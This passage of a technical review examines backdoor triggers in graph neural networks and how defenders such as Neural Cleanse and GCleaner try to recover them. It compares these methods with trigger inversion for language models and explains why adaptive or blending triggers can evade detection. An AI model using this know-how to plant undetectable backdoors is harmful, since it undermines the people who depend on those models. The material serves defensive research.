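The node numbers in a graph file are arbitrary. In the three-node line, the middle node is node 2, and adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 turns the line into a triangle. Another file might number the middle node 1, in which case the edge between nodes 1 and 3 already exists and adding it changes nothing. A fixed mask over the adjacency matrix can therefore make different changes to the same graph.

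Searching for the trigger therefore requires choosing which nodes it replaces in each graph. Xi and colleagues faced the same choice when they designed GTA. To limit the options, GTA always replaces a subgraph that has as many nodes as the trigger, and it picks the one that needs the fewest edge additions and deletions to become the trigger.

Even this restricted task is hard in general. Finding an exact copy of a pattern inside a graph, the subgraph isomorphism problem, is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Xi and colleagues adapted VF2, an algorithm that matches the trigger's nodes to the graph's nodes one by one and backtracks when a match fails. Their version also abandons a partial match once it is worse than the best complete match so far.

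For small triggers, the theoretical hardness makes little difference. Three trigger nodes can go onto a 16-node graph in 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ways, which a computer can check quickly. But fifteen trigger nodes can go onto a 73-node graph in about 2 × 10²⁷ ways.

The best trigger and the best place for it also depend on each other. Xi and colleagues start with a random subgraph and alternate between updating the trigger and updating the place. GCleaner avoids this loop by using an explainer to pick the least important nodes as the place before the search begins.

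The effect of placement varies widely between experiments. In the attack by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, placement mattered a great deal on Twitter data but hardly at all on COLLAB. Xu, Xue and Picek used GNNExplainer to rank the nodes of each graph by importance, then placed a dense random subgraph on random nodes, the most important nodes or the least important nodes. They used two datasets, Mutagenicity, which contains molecules, and facebook_ct1, which records activity in a Facebook community. The table gives the ASR in percent for GIN and for GraphSAGE, another common GNN.

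| Dataset and model | Random nodes | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.24 | 93.66 | 97.69 |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.73 | 73.55 | 82.24 |
| facebook_ct1, GIN | 100 | 95.35 | 100 |
| facebook_ct1, GraphSAGE | 64.23 | 67.22 | 69.57 |

Placing the trigger on the least important nodes gave a higher rate than placing it on the most important ones in every row, by 2 to 9 points. Xu, Xue and Picek suggest that a trigger on the most important nodes overwrites the structure that identifies a graph's class, so the model uses more of its capacity to tell the classes apart and learns the trigger less well.

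Zheng and colleagues found the opposite with motif triggers. They shortlisted the nodes with the highest degree and then chose those whose removal most changed the output of a stand-in model. This raised the ASR by 0.5 to 33 points over random placement of the same motif in all twelve combinations of four datasets and three models. The largest gain was on DBLP_v1, a dataset of publication records, where one model's ASR rose from 32 to 65 percent.

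The two papers' different definitions of importance do not fully explain their disagreement. Zheng and colleagues also tested the earlier attack that puts a trigger on the nodes GNNExplainer ranks highest, and it did better than a random subgraph placed at random in ten of the twelve combinations. The cause remains unclear because the papers have no dataset in common and used different poisoning rates, 5 percent of the training graphs in one and 10 percent in the other.

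Placement affects the success of feature triggers too. In *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) changed 5 percent of a node's feature dimensions in two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer. With a graph convolutional network on Cora, the ASR was 98.65 percent when they changed the least important dimensions and 90.08 percent when they changed the most important ones. In the other three combinations of dataset and model, the gap was between 1 and 2 points. All the Cora nodes on which the weaker attack failed kept their original class, which suggests that the model still detected that class's features.

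Feature dimensions do have shared coordinates, since a given column stands for the same word in every node. But this attack ranks the dimensions separately for each node, so the trigger can occupy different columns in different nodes. A search for one fixed mask over the columns would not find the trigger.

All these experiments used the same placement rule in training and testing, so they show how well a model learns a trigger in a given kind of place. A defender's search will often try the right pattern in the wrong place, and the experiments do not measure what happens then.

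### Edges and features can substitute for each other

Suppose a node has one neighbour, with feature 1. An attacker's trigger attaches a second neighbour, also with feature 1, so under sum aggregation the node receives 1 + 1 = 2. A search could instead keep the same edges and change the first neighbour's feature from 1 to 2. The node would again receive 2, so its update would be the same.

The readout may not separate the two cases either. If the node's own feature is 0, the values of all nodes add up to 2 at the start and 4 after one round in both graphs. The totals first differ after the second round, when they are 10 with the extra neighbour and 8 with the changed feature. The output of a one-layer model that sums its node values therefore can't show which trigger the attacker planted, while the output of a two-layer model might.

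Mean aggregation separates this pair but confuses others.

| Features of the neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |

A mean depends only on the proportions of the features, so one neighbour with feature 1 gives the same mean as two. If every node in a graph has the same feature, averaging gives every node the same value whatever the edges are. A trigger made only of edges then could not change the embeddings, so a search would have nothing to find.

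Adding each node's degree to its features removes this ambiguity in principle, because a classifier can multiply the mean by the degree to get the sum, as *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (2026) points out. Trained models do not necessarily learn to do this. On REDDIT-BINARY, a two-class dataset of online discussions with identical node features, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* reports 50 percent accuracy for mean aggregation. Using degrees as features raised accuracy to 71.2 percent, but sum aggregation reached 92.4 percent without them.

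The same paper ranks sum above mean and maximum, assuming that the model transforms the features suitably before adding them. A suitable transformation prevents the collision between 2 and 1, 1. For example, if feature 1 becomes the vector (1, 0) and feature 2 becomes (0, 1), the neighbourhood 2 sums to (0, 1) and the neighbourhood 1, 1 sums to (2, 0). When the features come from a countable set and neighbourhoods have a bounded size, some transformation always gives different neighbourhoods different sums, but simple layers may be unable to represent it. If a layer multiplies each feature by a weight w and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, these two neighbourhoods have the same sum for every w, because ReLU(2w) = 2 ReLU(w).

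A search with continuous features has this problem even when real nodes have one-hot features, which would otherwise seem to prevent it. Two neighbours that each have features (1, 0) send a total of (2, 0), and so does one neighbour with features (2, 0). No real node has the features (2, 0), but a search like GCleaner's can return them. For real-valued features, *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) proves that at least n continuous aggregators are needed to distinguish all neighbourhoods of n nodes. With two neighbours, for example, the sum alone doesn't determine both values, but the sum and the maximum together do.

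Even with ideal aggregation, message passing can distinguish two graphs only if the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) describes the test as repeated colouring. Nodes with the same features start with the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its old colour and how many of its neighbours have each colour. The test distinguishes the two graphs if they end up with different numbers of nodes in some colour.

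The test cannot distinguish, for example, a ring of six identical nodes from a pair of separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours of its own colour, so all the nodes always have the same colour. If an attacker planted the ring on six nodes with no edges to the rest of the graph, no search based on the model's output could tell it from two triangles.

Stronger versions of the test assign colours to groups of k nodes instead of single nodes, and researchers have built networks to match them. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that the computation these networks need grows as n to the power k for a graph of n nodes. With k = 3, an average COLLAB graph has about 400,000 groups. According to the same survey, none of these alternatives has replaced plain sum aggregation in routine use.

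A model may also treat two patterns alike even though its architecture could distinguish them. Zheng and colleagues planted one motif during training and tested others afterwards. On AIDS, a model trained with a triangle had an ASR of 84.13 percent with the triangle and 84.63 percent with a closed loop of four nodes. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, a model trained with one four-node motif had an ASR of 63.33 percent with that motif and 71.75 percent with four fully connected nodes. A search for the most effective pattern would rank the fully connected one above the planted motif, although the attacker never used it.

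### No common unit for trigger size

Neural Cleanse needs a single number for a trigger's size, both in its penalty and in its outlier test. For a graph trigger that changes edges and features, one could use

cost = number of edges changed + α × total feature change

The weight α determines how much feature change counts as one edge, and the data doesn't determine its value. In the three-node line, either adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 or raising node 2's feature by 1 brings the total after one round to 9. The first change has size 1 and the second has size α. If the feature is an amount of money and someone converts it from thousands of dollars to dollars, the size of the second change becomes 1,000α, even though a model with its weights on that feature divided by 1,000 would make exactly the same predictions.

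The choice of α, the weight on feature changes, can decide which class looks suspicious. Suppose the smallest trigger for class A changes four edges, while the smallest for class B changes one edge and shifts the features by 2. With α = 1, the trigger sizes are 4 for A and 3 for B, so B is easier to reach. With α = 2, they are 4 and 5, so A is easier to reach.

The minimum perturbation cost (MPC), which Xi and colleagues use to adapt Neural Cleanse, adds edge changes and feature changes without a weight, so the encoding of the data effectively sets α. With one-hot features, replacing one chemical element with another always adds 2 to the MPC, because one entry drops to 0 and another rises to 1. Changing an undirected edge adds 1 or 2, depending on whether one or both of its entries in the adjacency matrix are counted. If the features are one-hot degrees, adding an edge also changes the degrees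 of two nodes, which adds 4 to the feature change.

Attack designers have not settled on a measure either. Xi and colleagues set the number of trigger nodes and, separately, the share of features that the attack may change. Xu, Xue and Picek use a share of the average number of nodes together with edge density, and Zheng and colleagues limit the number of edges. A triangle has three nodes and three edges in any graph, but those nodes make up 19 percent of an average AIDS graph and 4 percent of an average COLLAB graph.

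There may be no fixed exchange rate between edges and features, because their effects interact. Xi and colleagues varied the limits on trigger size and feature changes for node classification on their Bitcoin graph. Adding nodes to the trigger raised the attack success rate when the attack could change half of the features, but sometimes lowered it when the attack could change only 1 percent. They attribute the drop to the attack having to move every node within reach of the trigger to the target class, since the number of those nodes grows faster than the trigger.

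GCleaner fixes the number of trigger nodes in advance, so it does not need a unit for measuring trigger size. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the exact number is unimportant because several rounds of message passing tend to concentrate a trigger's influence on one critical node. But with the number fixed, the size of a recovered trigger can no longer serve as evidence that its class is the target.

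### The comparison with text

Text is discrete too, and its search space can be just as large. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) count about 30,000 candidates for each token (a word or part of a word), so a seven-token trigger has about 2 × 10³¹ possibilities, close to the number of topologies for a COLLAB trigger. The paper's method searches without gradients, starting from a shortlist of single tokens and adding one token at a time.

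Trigger placement is also a problem in text, though a milder one. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that an attacker can add a trigger before or after a prompt or replace part of the prompt with it. But every text has a beginning and an end, so "at the beginning" refers to the same position in every text. Trigger size is also simpler, because a defender can count tokens.

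Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, replace the gradient search with a large language model that proposes triggers. They first identify the target class from the training examples on which the classifier's confidence varies most during early training. The language model then looks for unusual patterns in that class's texts and inserts its best guess into texts from the other classes. The backdoored classifier's loss on those texts guides the next guess. In one example, the language model picked out "cf" in the first round, and inserting it in a later round flipped the classifier's prediction.

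After Zhang, Gao and colleagues retrained the classifiers on correctly labelled texts containing the recovered triggers, the average ASR fell from 93.29 to 14.29 percent across three datasets and four attacks. The next best defence left it at 27.98 percent. Average clean accuracy fell by about 3 points, but in one case it dropped from 91 to 70 percent. Without the repeated feedback, the ASR for a trigger sentence on one dataset was 100 percent instead of 7.78 percent.

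A defender with only a downloaded GNN could not copy this approach directly. The language model's first candidates come from the poisoned training texts, and the model has learned ordinary English broadly enough to pick out strings that are out of place. A graph search would need another source of candidates, and ordinary structure in a molecule differs from ordinary structure in a payment network.

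## Universal triggers and triggers fitted to each graph

Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that moves every input into the target class. GTA generates a new trigger for each graph, so a model backdoored with GTA may have no such pattern. Xi and colleagues tested this by adapting Neural Cleanse to graphs and running it on models they had backdoored.

### Three degrees of universality

A graph trigger has a topology and node features, and each can be the same for all graphs or differ between them. Xi and colleagues ran their search in three settings:

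- Fully shared: one topology and one set of node features for all graphs.
- Shared topology: one topology for all graphs, with features fitted to each graph.
- Fully adapted: topology and features both fitted to each graph.

The settings give the search very different amounts of freedom. Suppose the trigger has three nodes with ten features each, and the defender has 100 graphs. A fully shared trigger has 3 possible edges and 30 feature values, so the search must find 33 values that work on all 100 graphs. If only the topology is shared, there are 3,003 unknowns, and with full adaptation there are 3,300, or 33 for each graph.

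Any trigger shared by all graphs is also allowed in the two more adaptive settings, so a perfect search would never return a higher cost in a more adaptive setting. Xi and colleagues did observe that costs fell. But lower costs do not make the search better at detecting backdoors. In the fully adapted setting, the search treats each graph separately and so looks for ordinary adversarial examples, which clean models also have.

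### Why inversion needs a common shortcut

Suppose a defender has four graphs outside class y. In a clean model, changing one edge moves any of them into class y, but the edge is different in each graph. Ignoring placement, a single pattern that moves all four has to change four edges. If an attacker plants a universal one-edge trigger, changing one edge moves all four. If the trigger is adaptive and changes a different edge in each graph, a shared pattern again has to change four edges.

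| Model | Edges in the smallest shared pattern | Edges per graph if fitted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 1 |
| Universal trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive trigger | 4 | 1 |

Only the search for a shared pattern distinguishes any of these models from a clean one, and it detects only the universal trigger. A search fitted to each graph could still help if the backdoor made the change each graph needs smaller than in a clean model, but an attacker doesn't have to design the backdoor that way.

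There is good evidence that clean image models lack small shared triggers. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) cite work showing that a single perturbation that changes the predictions for a whole group of images is typically much larger than the smallest perturbation needed for each image alone.

### The minimum perturbation cost

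To run the search on graphs, Xi and colleagues first define the cost of replacing a subgraph g, with nodes u₁ to uₙ, by a trigger g_t, with nodes v₁ to vₙ:

Δ(g_t, g) = ‖[X_v₁, …, X_vₙ] − [X_u₁, …, X_uₙ]‖₁

Here X is a vector of a node's connections and features, the square brackets join the vectors end to end, and the L1 norm adds up the absolute differences.

For example, suppose the trigger is a triangle whose three nodes all have feature 1, and it replaces a line of three nodes with features 1, 0 and 2. If each node's row of the adjacency matrix represents its connections, the new edge between nodes 1 and 3 changes two entries, which adds 2 to the cost. The features of nodes 2 and 3 each change by 1, which adds another 2, for a total cost of 4.

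The minimum perturbation cost (MPC) for class y is then

min over g_t of Σ_G min over g in G of Δ(g_t, g), subject to h(f(G ⊖ g ⊕ g_t)) = y

The sum covers the defender's clean graphs outside class y. In each term, G ⊖ g ⊕ g_t is the graph G with g replaced by the trigger. The GNN f turns this graph into an embedding, from which the classifier h predicts a class. The inner minimum is over places to put the trigger in each graph, and the outer minimum is over triggers. In the more adaptive settings, some or all of the trigger can also vary with G.

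In Neural Cleanse, a mask has the same size on every image, but even a fully shared graph trigger changes some graphs more than others, depending on what it replaces. The search therefore produces a distribution of change sizes for each class, so a defender can compare two classes statistically.

### The inspection experiment

Xi and colleagues used the publicly available model pre-trained on ChEMBL, a database of molecules, and transferred it to Toxicant, a two-class dataset of 10,315 molecules. The target was class 1, which contains 1,333 of the molecules. They drew 100 graphs from each class and ran the search on one benign model and three backdoored ones.

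Two of the three backdoored models had universal triggers, made by the attacks BL-I and BL-II, and the third had GTA's adaptive trigger. BL-I's trigger is always a complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, and the attack optimises one feature vector that all the nodes share. BL-II also optimises the edges and gives each node its own feature vector. In this transfer task, with default settings, the ASR was 83.5 percent for BL-I and 86.0 percent for BL-II, both at least ten percentage points below GTA's.

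Xi and colleagues compared the costs of the two classes with a one-tailed Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The table gives the p-values.

| Search setting | Benign | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Shared topology | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Fully adapted | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 0.084 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

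A small p-value here is evidence against a backdoor, because the null hypothesis is that the target class has the lower cost, which is what a backdoor should produce. A large p-value means only that the data are compatible with a backdoor. Most readers would expect a small p-value to be evidence for a backdoor, since a null hypothesis usually states that nothing unusual is going on.

In all three settings, the test clears the benign model and the GTA model at the 5 percent significance level, but does not clear either universal trigger. In the shared-topology setting, GTA even has a smaller p-value than the benign model.

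The p-values exaggerate the differences between the models. With 100 costs per class, a one-sided p-value is approximately exp(−100D²), where D is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. In the fully shared setting, D is about 0.44 for the benign model, 0.38 for GTA, 0.13 for BL-II and 0 for BL-I. In the benign model, there is a cost below which the share of moves into class 0 is about 44 percentage points higher than the share of moves into class 1. GTA reduces this gap only slightly, while the universal triggers remove most or all of it.

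Even in the benign model, class 1 was harder to reach than class 0 over at least part of the range. Xi and colleagues attribute such differences to the different distributions of graphs in the classes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a related problem, in which strong natural features can make a clean class score about as high on a detection statistic as the target class. Its method suppresses each class's natural features before computing the statistic, so that mainly the trigger's contribution remains.

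The inequality is a serious problem for a defender who does not know the target class and has to test both. In the benign model, moves into class 0 had the lower cost. If the defender suspected class 0 was the target, the null hypothesis would be that class 0 has the lower cost, and the data would generally support it. Unless the two distributions cross, the test would leave the benign model under suspicion. The reported test separates benign and universally backdoored models only because Xi and colleagues knew which class to test.

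### Why GTA looked benign

Xi and colleagues suggest that GTA gives each graph its own shortcut to the target class, whereas Neural Cleanse assumes that all inputs share one. This would explain why the fully shared search failed, but not why the fully adapted search also failed, since that search could return a different shortcut for every graph. As in the edge example, the likely reason is that small changes to individual graphs can also change a clean model's predictions, so finding such changes reveals little about a backdoor. The gap between benign and universally backdoored models also narrows in this setting, where BL-II's p-value of 0.084 is close to the 0.05 at which the test would have cleared it.

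The GTA model may also have had a good shared trigger that the search missed. Searching over edges and placements is difficult, so a high cost might reflect a poor search. Inserting triggers that GTA generated for one graph into other graphs and measuring the ASR would test this directly.

Four models are far too few to estimate error rates. One benign model without a false alarm is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 95 percent. Twenty such models would lower that limit to 14 percent. Detecting two universal backdoors out of two is compatible with a detection rate as low as 22 percent, even if BL-I and BL-II count as draws from the same population. The extreme p-values don't narrow these ranges, because they reflect variation between graphs within one model. Another benign model, or another run of the search on the same model, could give a different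 result. In the fully shared setting, the 100 costs are also not fully independent, because they all depend on the same recovered trigger.

A later experiment with a simpler search showed a similar pattern. In *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that moves all graphs into a given class when added to every node's features. For the model with the fixed subgraph trigger of Zhang, Jia and colleagues, the size of this perturbation differed clearly between the two classes. The model with ABARC, the adaptive trigger introduced in the paper, resembled the benign model.

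For node classification, the search detected none of the attacks that Dong, Li and colleagues tried, including the one by Xu, Xue and Picek that puts fixed values in different columns for different nodes. A shortage of classes was not the main problem, since the datasets had six or seven. Dong, Li and colleagues were testing their own attack, as Xi and colleagues had done, so neither group had a reason to make the search as strong as possible.

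### The anomaly index with two classes

Comparing distributions also avoids a more basic failure of Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, which cannot flag any class in a two-class model. The index divides a class's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median of these distances across classes.

Let the smallest triggers for the two classes have sizes a and b, with a < b. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, (a + b)/2, so both sizes lie (b − a)/2 from it. The median of these two equal distances is also (b − a)/2. For both classes, the anomaly index is

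[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

With only two classes, an outlier test has no majority to compare the outlier with. If the trigger sizes differ, both classes score 0.67 regardless of the sizes, whether they are 49 and 50 or 1 and 1,000, and the threshold for suspicion is 2. If the sizes are equal, the index is zero divided by zero. Replacing the median with the mean does not help, because two numbers are also equally far from their mean.

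With three classes, the index can work, but it depends heavily on how close together the two clean classes happen to be.

| Trigger sizes | Median distance | Index of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 15 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 8, 10, 10.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

The index misses a trigger a tenth the size of the next smallest, yet flags one that is only 20 percent smaller.

This rules out the standard test on much of the graph literature's data. Five of the seven datasets that Xi and colleagues used have two classes, as do two of the four in the GCleaner evaluation. Across these two papers and the ABARC paper, the graph-classification experiments use eight different datasets, six of which have two classes: AIDS, Bitcoin, Toxicant, PROTEINS_full and two malware datasets, WinMal and AndroZoo. Many practical questions, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent, also have only two answers.

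Xiang and colleagues proposed a test that avoids the comparison between classes. The test takes two random inputs X and Y from the same class, finds a perturbation close to the smallest that changes the prediction for X, and checks whether it also changes the prediction for Y. The expected transferability (ET) is the probability that it does. In practice, they repeat the search from random starting points for each input and count the other inputs whose predictions change under at least one of the resulting perturbations.

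Let P_both be the probability that transfer works in both directions, from X to Y and from Y to X, and P_neither the probability that it works in neither. Each direction works with probability ET. Adding the two counts the "both" case twice and the "exactly one" case once, so

2 ET = 2 P_both + (1 − P_both − P_neither)

ET = ½ + ½ (P_both − P_neither)

In a clean model, different inputs usually need different perturbations. If perturbations transfer in both directions for 5 percent of input pairs and in neither direction for 80 percent, ET is 0.125. A universal trigger works on both inputs in a pair, so transfer might instead succeed in both directions for 90 percent of pairs and in neither for 5 percent, which gives an ET of 0.925. The natural threshold is ½, and it does not depend on the number of classes or the units of trigger size. Xiang and colleagues report good results with this threshold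 on six image datasets.

Using the test on graphs would still require a rule for placing one graph's perturbation in another. The test solves the two-class problem but not the problem of adaptive triggers, because it would still look for a universal trigger. If GTA's triggers really differ from graph to graph, a change that works on one will often fail on the next, and ET could stay below ½.

### What adaptive triggers still have in common

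GTA uses one generator to make a different trigger for each graph. For each node in the subgraph it will replace, the generator computes a vector z from the node's features and surroundings. It then connects two trigger nodes if their transformed vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and it computes each node's new features as σ(Wz + b), where W and b are trained weights. A defender could try to recover these weights instead of a trigger pattern. If z had 16 entries, the two transformations and b would have 528 weights in total, regardless of the number of graphs.

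However, the defender does not know the form of the attacker's generator, and would have to search with one flexible enough to imitate many kinds. With enough flexibility, that generator could produce a separate adversarial example for each graph, and the search would again be fully adapted to each graph. A useful search has to allow some variation between graphs, but not too much.

ABARC's trigger for node classification applies the same simple rule to every node. The attack finds the node's most important features and raises them all to the same value. In an example with ten binary features, it sets three of them to 1. The selected features can differ from node to node.

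The triggers may also be less varied than their designers intended. In *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the triggers of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, three attacks on node classification that use trained generators. UGBA keeps trigger nodes similar to their neighbours, and DPGBA, from *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024), keeps their features close to the distribution of the clean data. For each trigger node attached to a target node, Liu, Huang and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between its features and those of the other trigger nodes.

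On the citation network Cora, almost all the triggers from GTA and DPGBA had the same feature vector. UGBA's triggers varied more but were still much more alike than clean nodes. The triggers' structure also varied little. Within each of three citation networks, GTA's attached nodes all had the same degree, as did DPGBA's. UGBA's degrees varied only on Cora, with a mean of 2.7 and a variance of 0.45.

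A generator that returns almost the same trigger every time has effectively produced a universal trigger, which a search for one shared trigger could in principle find. This seems to conflict with Xi and colleagues' explanation that each graph has its own shortcut. But their inspection experiment used models that classify whole molecules, while Liu, Huang and colleagues attached triggers to nodes in citation networks. It is an open question whether GTA's triggers are also nearly identical on molecules. The answer would help determine whether the search failed because no shared trigger existed or because it could not find one.

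*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) argues that a trigger can usually be detected by either an unusual internal pattern or an unusually strong influence on the prediction. The influence is harder for an attacker to hide than the pattern, because a trigger has to overcome the evidence for the correct class. On OGB-arXiv, a larger citation network, GTA and DPGBA triggers remained distinguishable from normal nodes. But these measurements, like those of Liu, Huang and colleagues, used actual triggers, which someone with only the model does not have.

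The triggers may also have a common effect inside the model even if they look different. GTA's training minimises the distance between the embeddings of triggered graphs and ordinary target-class graphs, so its triggers all move graphs towards the same region of the embedding space. FeatureRE relies on a similar regularity in image models, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* measures it as the difference between the average features of triggered and clean images. Computing that difference requires the original trigger, so a defender would have to find the shared region some other way, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues do with GCleaner.

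### Triggers designed to blend in

Newer attacks try to remove the regularities that make triggers easy to recognise. ABARC keeps each changed feature within the range and type of the real data and requires the modified graph or node to stay similar to the original. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) aims for diverse triggers whose structure stays within the normal distribution. *HeteroHBA* (2025), an attack on graphs with several types of nodes, matches the statistics of trigger features to those of clean nodes and penalises connection patterns that are too similar to one another. This penalty discourages the kind of structural similarity that Liu, Huang and colleagues found.

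If these constraints work as intended, searching for one small pattern will be less effective, because the triggers are more diverse and any single pattern covers fewer graphs. Triggers that resemble ordinary structure are also harder to distinguish from a class's natural features, so a defender may recover one and dismiss it. But the defender can also use the constraints to narrow the search. If an attacker uses only realistic features and connections, the search can exclude unrealistic triggers, such as those with fractional atoms.

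*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) attacks models pre-trained on graphs from many domains. A fixed trigger would look out of place in some of these domains, so the attack uses a generator that fits a three-node trigger to each target node. The generator also receives a chosen target embedding as input, so triggers with different features can still share the same target embedding.

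## Searching for a trigger in the model's embeddings

GCleaner, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues published in October 2024, searches for a pattern that gives very different graphs nearly the same embedding, then trains the model to ignore that pattern. It uses neither a candidate target class nor a measure of trigger size. Neural Cleanse needs both, and both cause problems on graphs.

### What a trigger does to the embeddings

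A backdoored model predicts the target class for any graph that contains the trigger, so the differences between those graphs must be lost somewhere between the input and the prediction. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues checked whether this already happens in the embeddings. They used cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the average similarity between inputs for one clean model and four backdoored ones.

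| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Random subgraph (Zhang, Jia and colleagues) | 0.498 | 0.874 |
| GTA | 0.471 | 0.793 |
| Explainer-placed subgraph (Xu, Xue and Picek) | 0.425 | 0.914 |
| Motif | 0.417 | 0.875 |

The trigger raises the similarity by 0.04 in the clean model and by 0.32 to 0.49 in the backdoored ones. GTA has the smallest rise of the four attacks, as expected, because its triggers differ from graph to graph, but its similarity of 0.793 is still almost twice the clean model's. This supports the idea that GTA's triggers have a common effect inside the model even when they share no pattern.

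A trigger makes a backdoored model's embeddings more similar to each other, but the effect is weaker on graphs than on images. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) introduced DECREE, a detector for image encoders, models that output embeddings instead of classes. On 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images, the trigger raised the average similarity between embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

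A working trigger puts every graph into one predicted class, and graphs of the same class tend to have similar embeddings, so some of the rise on graphs may occur without a special trigger region. Comparing the triggered graphs with clean graphs of the target class would show how much of the rise this explains. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of the embeddings on AIDS, the triggered graphs form their own cluster. The plots use t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but distorts the distances between clusters, so they are better evidence that the cluster exists than of where it lies. The description of the sample also contains an error, because it includes 600 graphs from class 0 and AIDS has only 400 graphs in that class.

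The paper also supports the premise by saying that a model learns triggered data much faster than clean data. But in their evaluation, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues contradict this by saying that GNNs are less likely to learn triggers fast. They use this to explain the poor results of a rival defence that depends on fast learning of triggers. The similarity figures do not depend on which claim is right.

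### One step of the search

The search starts from the defender's clean graphs and a number of trigger nodes, n, that the defender fixes in advance. It then repeats the following steps on batches of graphs:

1. GNNExplainer scores the nodes of each graph by how much they contribute to the model's prediction.
2. The search picks the n nodes with the lowest scores.
3. A small neural network, the generator, reads the features of those nodes and outputs n trigger nodes to replace them.
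4. The suspect model computes an embedding for each altered graph.
5. A loss compares the embeddings pair by pair, and gradient descent adjusts the generator to make them more similar.

The suspect model stays fixed throughout. The scores in the first step depend only on the clean graphs, so the defender can compute them once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues run the search for 20 passes over the clean data. Sixty graphs give 1,770 different pairs to compare.

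The generator is their equation 6:

X_t = W_f · MLP(x)

A_t = W_a · MLP(x)

Here x holds the features of the nodes that the trigger will replace. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a plain neural network, turns x into an intermediate vector. The trained matrix W_f turns that vector into the features X_t of the trigger nodes, and W_a turns it into their adjacency matrix A_t. If the trigger has three nodes with ten features each, X_t has 30 entries and A_t has 9. With an intermediate vector of 16 numbers, W_f would have 480 weights and W_a would have 144. Every graph uses the same weights.

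The forward pass rounds A_t to zeros and ones, while X_t stays continuous. A_t covers only the edges among the trigger nodes. The trigger nodes presumably keep the replaced nodes' edges to the rest of the graph.

### Why the trigger goes on the least important nodes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues want a "hard" trigger, meaning one strong enough to override the graph's own evidence about its class. Placing it on the least important nodes leaves that evidence intact.

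Suppose a model adds up one number per node and predicts class A if the total is above 3. A graph has nodes with values 4, 1 and 1, so the total is 6. If the search replaces the node with value 4 with a blank node of value 0, the total drops to 2 and the prediction changes. The search has only deleted the evidence for class A, not activated a backdoor. If it instead replaces a node with value 1, a blank node leaves the total at 5. The new node must contribute −2 or less to change the prediction, because the most important node is still in the graph.

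GCleaner's search also differs from the attacks it has to undo in where it places the trigger. Xu, Xue and Picek's attack, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues implement it, puts the trigger on the most important nodes, so the model learned that trigger on graphs that were missing their main evidence. The recovered trigger has to work in the weakest places, so it may have to be stronger than the planted one.

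The choice of explainer seems to matter little, since three explainers gave similar results after unlearning, though random placement did worse. The explainer has more nodes to choose from in larger graphs. In COLLAB, it can leave about 58 of 73 nodes untouched, but an average Fingerprint graph has eight nodes, and removing even the two least important may remove evidence.

The loss does not measure whether the prediction changed. It tests hardness mainly through pairs of graphs from different classes, because a weak pattern would leave their embeddings far apart. Pairs from the same class are a much weaker test because their embeddings are similar from the start. If sixty AIDS graphs have the same class proportions as the full dataset, 48 belong to class 1 and 12 to class 0, so only about a third of the pairs contain one graph from each class. A defender could raise that share to about half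 by sampling the classes equally.

### The similarity loss and its sign

Write G′_p and G′_q for two graphs with the generated trigger in place, and F for the model's embedding. Equation 7 defines

L(p, q) = −cos(F(G′_p), F(G′_q))

and equation 8 sets the goal for the generator's weights θ_g:

minimise over θ_g: Σ_p Σ_q max(0, T − L(p, q))

where T is a similarity threshold and both sums run over the batch. As printed, the two equations make the search do the opposite of what the text describes. Because L is the negative cosine, T − L equals T + cos, so lowering the loss lowers the similarity. No choice of T repairs this, since the printed loss never falls when the cosine rises. The version of November 2024 prints the equations this way.

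The form that works uses the positive cosine:

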